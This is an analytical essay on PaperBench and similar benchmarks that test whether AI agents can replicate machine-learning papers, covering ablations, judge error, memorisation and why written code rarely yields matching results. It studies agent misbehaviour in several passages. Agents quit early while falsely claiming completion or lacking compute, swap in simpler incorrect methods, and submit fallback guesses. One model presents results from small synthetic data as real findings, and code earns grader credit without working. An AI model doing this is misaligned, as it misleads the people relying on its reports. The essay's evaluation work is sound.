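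Related repositories mattered more for a paper on adapting image generators to small datasets. The score fell from 50.6% to 13.9% without them, but only to 38.4% without the list. The paper explains its goal and method, but other people's repositories supplied many practical details it leaves out, such as how to organise the training code and save its output.

Both changes help the system cover more of what a paper did, which replication requires, so the gains don't come only from how the code is graded. But a system can earn a lot of credit by including every named method and setting without getting the harder ones right. Mentioning a comparison method in a configuration file is much easier than making it perform as it did in the paper, and a judge that doesn't run the code may struggle to tell the difference.

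The ablations also don't explain the highest score, ReproAgent's 73.7%, because they used only Gemini. The list might help Claude less than Gemini if Claude keeps better track of the paper, or more if Claude uses the list better. The score could be due much more to the model than to the procedure.

In the code-library study, the code samples mattered most. PaperCoder's score fell 4.6 points without them, 2.1 points without the overview of each paper, and 1.1 points without the descriptions of techniques. Raw code from other repositories helped, but samples that a language model had rewritten without checking their relevance misled the agents. These samples looked polished and resembled what the agents needed, but were technically irrelevant.

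The library's benefit was very uneven. With o3-mini, BasicAgent gained 24 points on the paper about how DPO makes a language model less toxic, but lost a fraction of a point on the one about functional reward encodings. The DPO paper's rubric has only 36 code leaves, and without this paper the average gains shrink considerably:

| Agent with o3-mini | Gain over five papers | Gain without the DPO paper |
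|---|---|---|
| BasicAgent | 6.7 points | 2.3 points |
| IterativeAgent | 7.3 points | 3.8 points |
| PaperCoder | 10.9 points | 7.8 points |

*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* offers a reasonable explanation. The DPO paper analyses and combines existing techniques, so other repositories contain much of the code it needs. Less of that code exists for a paper that introduces a new architecture. Agents with the library also sometimes copied generic code instead of writing the paper's version, or concentrated on the central techniques and neglected the rest.

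If this explanation is right, a gain on Code-Dev may reflect how much related code exists more than an agent's ability to work out an unfamiliar method. That ability matters most for replicating new research, where nobody has published anything similar.

### Whether the gains carry over to the full benchmark

*ReproAgent* and the code-library study report code-only scores for their own systems but no full scores, and Chen and colleagues report only full scores. The original study's scaffold changes therefore remain the best evidence on how a gain in the code-only score relates to a gain in the full score.

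AiScientist shows that better organisation can raise the full score. A coordinating agent assigns reading, planning, coding and experiments to specialised agents, which record their decisions and failures in shared files. An agent that returns to a problem hours later can then see what others have tried. The table compares AiScientist with the two original scaffolds under the same conditions.

| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent | AiScientist |
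|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.3% | 20.6% | 30.5% |
| GLM-5 | 22.6% | 22.4% | 33.7% |

Chen and colleagues also tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which scored 29.5% with GPT-5.5. Without the shared files, AiScientist's score with GLM-5 fell by 6.4 points but still beat the better of the two simple scaffolds by 4.7 points. IterativeAgent, which had almost doubled o1's full score, made hardly any difference with these newer models, so AiScientist's advantage is less likely to come only from working longer.

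These gains might reflect more working experiments, better code or both. If code carries 55% of the weight, an agent could score 33.7% by earning 61% of the code credit and nothing else. AiScientist's largest gain with GLM-5 was 33 points, on the paper about neural networks that solve differential equations, whose rubric consists mostly of Execution leaves. AiScientist may have run many more of that paper's experiments than the other agents did, but this is a guess without separate scores for each level.

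The same uncertainty makes it hard to use model makers' own PaperBench figures. OpenAI's system cards report total scores on ten papers. Kimi's testing notes for K2.5 describe the setups for several coding benchmarks and list coding scores as averages of five runs, but they give no version, judge or time limit for PaperBench. The version matters a lot because a score in the low 60s would be ordinary for a recent system on Code-Dev, but nearly twice AiScientist's best result on the full benchmark.

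### Comparisons with human experts

DeepCode scored 73.5% and ReproAgent 73.7%, slightly above the 72.4% code score of the best human attempts in the original study. This comparison isn't enough to conclude that AI systems now write replication code at least as well as people with PhD-level training in machine learning.

The human score covers three papers and the systems' scores cover 20. ReproAgent with Claude averaged 61% on its three worst papers and 87% on its three best. The same system could appear far behind people or far ahead of them, depending on which papers they attempted. A fair comparison would use only the three papers that people worked on.

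The human score of 72.4% also comes from a different task, because it is the code part of full replication attempts, in which people had 48 hours to get experiments running and match the paper's results. Waiting for training and fixing crashes left them less time to write code for other sections of the paper, and they had less reason to write code for experiments they couldn't finish. A system on Code-Dev can spend all its effort on writing code that covers the paper.

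Other conditions favoured people, because only the best of three human attempts counted, while ReproAgent made one attempt at each paper. Coming close to the human code score under those conditions is impressive, even if ReproAgent's lead of about one point means little.

The judge may also be too inaccurate to separate scores this high. If it misgraded 28% of code leaves, as in the earlier rough correction, flawless code would score 72%, and differences around that level would be mostly noise. The real error rates could be quite different. DeepCode scored 92.5% on one paper, so its judge can't have failed 28% of good leaves there. To compare human and AI code properly, the same judge would have to grade both, and people would have to check a sample of its grades.

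People ran part of their code and matched some of the papers' results. The Code-Dev scores of DeepCode and ReproAgent don't show whether either system could do the same, so even a clear win on code would not settle the more important comparison of execution and results.

### Memorised code

Newer models' training data may include the authors' code, which the blacklist can't prevent. PaperBench's rubrics have also been public since 2025, so a model trained on them could recall the grading criteria.

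Memorisation would probably raise code scores more than execution or result scores. Remembered code can pass a code leaf as soon as the agent writes it. The agent still has to install the right software, obtain the data, write a working reproduce.sh and finish the experiments within the time limit to earn execution and result credit. The papers' own repositories don't include that script. Working code from memory could still save an agent a lot of debugging, so its execution score might rise too.

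If code accounts for 55% of the weight, memorisation that raised an agent's code score by 20 points would raise its full score by 11 points without making it any better at replicating an unfamiliar paper. The increase would look the same as one from a better scaffold.

The code-library study gives an idea of how much relevant code can help. Using o3-mini throughout, BasicAgent scored 11.6% on the paper about adapting image generators. A library built for other papers raised this to 13.9%, and the score reached 44.6% after the team added research related to this paper. A model that remembers the authors' own code in enough detail could plausibly gain as much.

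It is unclear whether this has happened. ReproAgent scored low on the same paper without related repositories, which suggests that Gemini didn't remember the authors' code well. There is no such test for Claude, which produced the two highest code-only scores. Its large lead over Gemini on the forgetting paper could come from memory, or from being better at keeping track of the many details a rubric checks in a long project.

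New papers would offer a cleaner test of memorisation. If a system scored much lower on papers published after its model's training cutoff than on equally difficult PaperBench papers, memorisation would be a likely reason. Starace and colleagues keep a set of papers private, so OpenAI could already make a similar comparison, provided the authors' code for those papers isn't public either. Researchers without access to those papers could look for signs of copying in the submissions, such as unusual variable names or bugs that also appear in the authors' repositories but not in the paper.

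## Where replication fails between written code and matching results

On full PaperBench, o1 with IterativeAgent earned 43.3% of the credit for code, 4.5% for execution and none for results. Judge errors could explain part of the drop from code to execution, but probably not all of it. The rest comes from what agents did or failed to do between writing code and finishing an experiment.

### Five ways to fail an Execution leaf

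One Execution leaf from the forgetting paper requires reproduce.sh to run a forecasting method in seven setups and record the F1 scores. An agent can fail this leaf for very different reasons:

| What went wrong | Grade for the method's code | What a repair would take |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never wrote the method | Fail | Writing it |
| The code does something other than the method | Fail, unless the judge misses the mistake | Finding the mistake and correcting it |
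| reproduce.sh never calls the code | Pass | Adding a line to the script |
| The code crashes on the new machine | Pass | Often one more installation command |
| The script runs only some of the setups | Pass | A longer run |

The Execution leaf gets a 0 in every row, so the Execution score is the same whether the agent was one line of code or several days of work away from a finished experiment. The code score helps a little to tell these cases apart, because a low score means that much of the code was missing or wrong. But the rubric doesn't record which code leaves an Execution leaf depends on, so a reader can't match Execution failures to code failures.

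One error can also hide others. Suppose an agent implements ten experiments correctly but misspells a package name at the top of reproduce.sh, and the script stops at the first error. The log would show only the misspelled name, though later commands might also crash. The agent's Execution score would be 0%, the same as that of an agent that wrote only a data loader.

The judge records its reasons for every grade, so OpenAI could count the failed leaves by cause, but Starace and colleagues don't report such a count. They read several agents' logs by hand and describe the failures in general terms. The best available way to test each explanation is therefore to see how scores changed under different conditions.

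### How errors compound

An experiment needs several pieces of code to work together. Suppose it needs five, one each to load the data, build the model, train it, evaluate it and save the scores. If an agent has an independent 80% chance of getting each piece right, it gets all five right 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). To get all five right 80% of the time, it would need a 96% chance on each. If errors share a cause, the agent would get all five right more often than calculated here.

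In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly success falls as agents have to write more of an experiment. They deleted between one and five functions at a time from the public code of four machine-learning papers. Agents had to rewrite the functions, run the experiments with commands they were given, and report the results. An attempt succeeded only if every result was within 5% of what the original code produced.

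| Model | One function deleted | Two deleted, if errors were independent | Two deleted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 13.3% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1% | 7.3% | 2.1% |

The middle column is the square of the first, which is the success rate we would expect if errors were independent. Success fell at least that fast, but each level had at most 100 tasks, so most of the differences between the last two columns could be due to chance. The mix of tasks also changed, because one of the four papers supplies 39% of the single functions but 54% of the possible pairs. If that paper is unusually hard, its larger share would make the fall look steeper. With five functions deleted, most models almost never succeeded.

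These agents still had the rest of the original code, a working software environment and the exact commands to run. A PaperBench agent starts with none of these, so it must get many more things right. But Kim and colleagues limited each attempt to 30 minutes, 50 actions and $1 of model use, and a larger budget might have made the drop smaller.

An early mistake can also spread through a project without crashing anything or leaving an error in the log. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan et al., 2025) tested agents on 111 tasks from 20 astrophysics papers. One of the papers splits each line in a galaxy's spectrum into a narrow and a broad component, and its findings are about the gas that produces the broad one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fitted both components in the first task. For the second, it wrote new code that fitted only one component and recorded that the spectra had no broad one. In the fifth task,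 it combined measurements from both pieces of code, so its final figures mixed up the two kinds of gas.

Compounding coding errors could in principle explain the whole gap between o1's code and execution scores. If each Execution leaf needed three pieces of code, and o1 had an independent 43.3% chance of writing each correctly, it would have all three for 8% of the leaves. With four pieces, this falls to 4%, slightly below o1's actual Execution score of 4.5%. In that case, o1 could have been running almost everything it had fully written. However, this model does badly when the amount of code changes.

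### Stopping early

According to Starace and colleagues, the models that stopped early claimed either that they had finished or that they had met a problem they couldn't solve. An agent that quits after writing half the code never runs the rest, so early stopping is an obvious possible cause of the gap between written code and matching results.

When IterativeAgent stopped o1 from ending its runs early, o1's code score rose from 19.5% to 43.3%, but its Execution score went from 5.7% to 4.5%. If o1 had turned the extra code into finished experiments at the same rate as before, its Execution score would have reached about 13%. The compounding model with three pieces of code also predicts a rise, from 0.7% to 8%. Given the standard errors, the true change in Execution score could be anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, and even that rise would be well short of either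 prediction.

o3-mini showed the same pattern, with three times the code score and no change in execution. Claude wasn't stopping early in the first place, and its Execution score with BasicAgent was only 1.8%. Early stopping therefore explains much of the missing code but little of the missing execution.

o1 may have spread its extra work across the paper. With BasicAgent, it may have written a small part of the paper's code and got some of it running. With IterativeAgent, it may have added many more components without completing any more experiments. This would fit the scores, but checking it would require grades for individual leaves.

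The two scaffolds use different prompts, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of extra working time. BasicAgent's system prompt instructs the model to check that reproduce.sh reproduces every result, while IterativeAgent's prompts don't mention the script. Both agents received the task instructions, which include advice to test the script regularly, but without the second reminder o1 may have tested it less often with IterativeAgent. A version of BasicAgent that couldn't end the task would separate the two effects. Starace and colleagues suspect that Claude with such a version might outperform o1 with IterativeAgent, but they didn't run it.

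### More time

Giving o1 36 hours per paper instead of 12 seems to have slowly improved its weakest scores. Its execution score rose by 2.9 points, part of which could be chance, and its results score rose by 1.4, but its code score did not improve. At the same pace, o1 would need more than four further days to reach the 20.4% execution score that people achieved in 48 hours, although people worked on only three of the papers.

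Starace and colleagues also graded o1's work after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours on the four papers that people attempted. The total score rose quickly and mostly levelled off after the first hour. They conclude that o1 writes a lot of code at the start and then fails to work out how to improve it. None of the agents they tested planned well for the time available.

This plateau is in the Replication Score, which for o1 comes almost entirely from code. If Execution leaves made up 30% of the weight, a gain of 2.9 points in execution would add less than one point to the total. So o1 could have kept making slow progress on running its experiments without the curve visibly rising.

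The scaffold's handling of memory may have contributed to the plateau. When the conversation nears the limit of what the model can process, BasicAgent deletes old messages but keeps the instructions. IterativeAgent, which the team built from BasicAgent, probably does the same. After several hours, o1 may have had no record of what it had already tried or which parts of its code worked. Chen and colleagues' AiScientist keeps such a record in shared files, and it did worse without those files.

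The agents' time limit excluded time they spent retrying requests after server errors and rate limits from the model providers.

### Scripts that finish in minutes

All the agents' reproduce.sh scripts finished within the 12-hour limit on the fresh run, so the limit itself cost agents nothing.

The scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes. At most 9% can have run for an hour or more, and fewer than 1% for the full 12 hours, because larger shares would be enough on their own to push the average higher.

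The average runtime includes scripts that probably crashed within seconds, scripts that ran a small part of the paper's experiments, and scripts that may have completed a short experiment in full. But for many papers, a few minutes can't be enough to earn full execution credit. The rubric for the paper on neural networks that solve differential equations has 1,815 Execution leaves, so a script with the average runtime would have to satisfy more than five of them per second.

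Agents had to test their scripts within their own 12 hours, but they had time to test scripts that ran much longer than the ones they wrote. They had even more time for this if they wrote most of their code in the first hour, as o1's plateau suggests. They could also have submitted a longer-running version than the one they tested.

Ye and colleagues observed similar behaviour in astrophysics. Their agents often submitted early, wrongly claiming that they lacked computing power or that the task was impossible. They also deliberately replaced the paper's method with a simpler one. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet filtered a large catalogue of stars and was left with none. It tried several times to find the bug, then switched to an easier but incorrect approach.

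Limits on time and memory caused failures too. Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't write a program that ran fast enough to process one paper's large simulation files. Some complex tasks require the agent to make its code more efficient before the experiment can finish.

### Partial credit

The promise of partial credit in the instructions probably encouraged some models to stop early, since they usually justified stopping by claiming that their task was only a partial replication.

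Giving separate credit for code could have encouraged agents to write code for many parts of a paper instead of getting a few parts to run. Agents didn't see the rubric, but the toy example in their instructions showed separate grades for implementation, execution and result. An agent could infer that code earns credit even if it never runs.

o1's code score was almost identical on PaperBench and PaperBench Code-Dev, where running experiments earns no credit. If this incentive had strongly affected o1, its code score should have been higher on Code-Dev. People also received nearly the same instructions as the agents, including the same promise of partial credit, but scored much higher on execution.

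ReplicationBench gives further evidence that agents can behave this way without being rewarded for code. Ye and colleagues give credit only for correct final numbers, so an agent gains nothing from a program it doesn't run. Most of their agents still finished long before the six-hour limit. The median running time was 40 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored highest, and two minutes for o4-mini, which scored lowest.

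### Unable to run the code, or not trying

The forced-continuation experiment supports Starace and colleagues' view that models write a lot of code but fail at "integrating, testing, and successfully running" it. An agent that can't integrate and debug its code would gain credit for code but not for execution, as o1 did.

The same scores could also arise if o1 rarely tried to run a complete experiment, as the short scripts suggest, or if much of the credited code was wrong in ways the judge missed. In the second case, good testing would have revealed the errors, but o1 would still have had to write new code to fix them.

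Kim and colleagues provide more direct evidence on testing. Their agents' first attempts crashed 69.4% of the time. After debugging, 29.1% of runs recovered to code that ran, but only 18.6% ended with correct code, so about a third of the recovered runs still produced wrong results. Unlike a crash, a wrong result gives the agent no error message to start from and may look normal.

The study also compared two setups. In one, the agent chose its own next action. In the other, a fixed procedure found the relevant text and code, filled in the missing function and ran the experiment once. GPT-4o succeeded on 35.3% of tasks when choosing its own actions and on 8.3% with the fixed procedure. For o3-mini, the rates were closer, at 33.3% and 27.8%. Kim and colleagues think debugging may account for part of the benefit of choosing actions. If so, an agent that writes code for hours and seldom runs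 it misses one of its main ways to improve.

Experts who reviewed the astrophysics agents also rated their understanding of a task above their execution of it. Ten authors of the original papers scored three models' attempts from 1 to 5:

| Model | Understanding of the task | Quality of execution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.26 | 3.39 |
| o3 | 3.25 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.08 | 2.81 |

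The difference is large for Claude but small for the other two. Each author reviewed only one paper, the one of theirs on which agents had scored highest. The two scales are also defined differently, so a 3 on one may not equal a 3 on the other. "Execution" is broader here than in PaperBench, since it includes whether the implementation and reasoning were correct.

The ratings fit the claim that agents have more trouble carrying out research than understanding it. But Ye and colleagues also found many conceptual errors, such as leaving out a step that requires knowledge of the field. Code with such an error can run smoothly but compute the wrong quantity. More skill at running programs wouldn't help here, because the agent needs to understand the paper better.

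An engineer could distinguish between these explanations by fixing only reproduce.sh and the software installation in the agents' PaperBench submissions. If the Execution score rose sharply, the agents had written usable code but failed to connect it. If the experiments then finished with numbers far from the paper's, many of the methods were probably wrong. If there was still little to run, the agents had never written complete experiments.

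### Why finished experiments miss the result

Even people scored only 8.9% for results, less than half their score for execution. A finished run can miss the published result even if the method's code is correct.

Short training is one reason replications fail at this stage. A model trained for a tenth of the intended time will often perform worse than the fully trained model in the paper, and the judge compares the two. Short runs are still a good way to find mistakes if there is a suitable run to compare them with. Kim and colleagues shortened some experiments and ran the original code in the same shortened form. In a check on 92 attempts, 96% of those that passed the shortened tests also passed the full ones, and 95% of those that passed the full tests also passed the shortened ones. A PaperBench agent has no original code to run, so it may not know whether a poor early score comes from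 a bug or from too little training.

Papers also leave out details. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, argue that this missing knowledge is the main obstacle to automated replication. They use the term tacit knowledge for decisions that an agent can't work out from the paper alone, and they distinguish three kinds by what the agent would need to recover them:

- Relational knowledge covers details that authors omit because they expect readers to know related work. An agent can recover these from the papers it cites and their code.
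- Somatic knowledge is practical experience, such as judging from a training log whether an implementation is correct. An agent has to run the code and observe what happens.
- Collective knowledge consists of a research community's habits, such as the usual way to prepare a dataset. An agent has to compare many implementations to find them.

These categories depend on the agent, because a model that learned a field's conventions in training may infer a detail that another model would need to be given.

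Li and colleagues built a system that handles each kind in a separate step. It first sorts the code of related papers into parts it can reuse, must adapt or must write from scratch. It then repeatedly runs its code, compares the performance with the published figures and makes repairs. Finally, it looks for practices that recur across groups of similar papers. On 40 recent papers, the performance of its code differed from that of the official implementations by 10.04% on average.

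A gap of this size would be about eight points on the forgetting paper's F1 score of 79.32. A PaperBench leaf that requires a specific number would probably fail. A leaf that requires only that the score drop without the frequency prior could still pass if the error affected both versions about equally.

PaperBench fills some of these gaps with the authors' addenda, and agents may read related repositories that aren't on the blacklist. Neither can replace what an agent learns from running its own code. An agent that runs only short tests learns little this way, so the habits that lose it execution credit probably also make its results worse.

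Randomness in training can also cause a mismatch, especially when an effect is as small as the frequency prior's. In ReplicationBench, the papers' authors set a tolerance for each number to allow for this variation.

Having only one A10 could also prevent agents from matching some results, but agents miss most results even when the hardware is adequate. Ye and colleagues chose papers whose main computations take less than six hours on an ordinary workstation with one GPU, and they downloaded the data in advance. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 22%.

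It completed 88% of the tasks, so most of its failures were wrong answers rather than missing ones. Some of the answers may have been guesses, because agents occasionally submitted a fallback value when their analysis failed. The score could also differ in machine learning, where training a model to its published performance may take much longer than analysing an astronomical dataset.

Even a careful replicator may be unable to match some results, because the original code can have bugs. If a published number depends on a bug, an agent that follows the paper's description correctly will get a different number.

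The team could measure this limit by adding a reproduce.sh to each author's repository and grading it like any other submission. Its Result Match score would show how much of the result credit the authors' own code can earn on an A10. Without that figure, the human score of 8.9% is hard to judge. People may have missed results they could have matched with another week of work, or some of those results may have been unobtainable on the hardware provided.

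### What newer agents have overcome

The evidence so far comes mostly from models released in 2024 and 2025. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the central research question from each of two unpublished machine-learning papers. It had six days per question, $3,000 of API credit and additional credit for GPUs. The papers' original authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

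Opus 4.8 completed all the engineering for both projects without human help. The authors still clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments and found that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

Unlike in replication, the agent had no finished paper to follow and had to decide for itself what to test. But it still had to write, run and debug experiments over several days, which the original PaperBench agents did badly. On this evidence, crashes, missing packages and trouble with basic tools no longer stop the best agents, though two projects are too few to establish how reliably they avoid such problems.

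Other weaknesses resemble those of the older agents. In both projects, Opus 4.8 spent less than half of its API budget and finished with hours to spare, although it could monitor its spending and its instructions encouraged it to use the rest. It tested its ideas on small, hand-assembled or synthetic datasets, then presented the negative results as real findings. It gave up its most ambitious goals within the first ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, it mostly added caveats instead of running better experiments.

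Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex scaffold and found nearly all the same problems. The problems are therefore less likely to have come from a single model or scaffold.

It is less clear whether newer agents still stop too early. In Chen and colleagues' tests on PaperBench, forcing Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-5 to continue barely changed their scores. This could mean that they no longer quit at the first obstacle, or that they had nothing useful left to do with the extra time. Opus 4.8 worked for days but stopped before meeting its own standard for success.

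Unlike the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study, an agent replicating a paper can compare its results with those the paper reports. A large difference shows that something is wrong, and the agent can then look for the cause. Newer agents might therefore match more of PaperBench's results than their poor judgement in open-ended research would suggest, provided they run the experiments at a realistic size and keep working when their results differ from the paper's.
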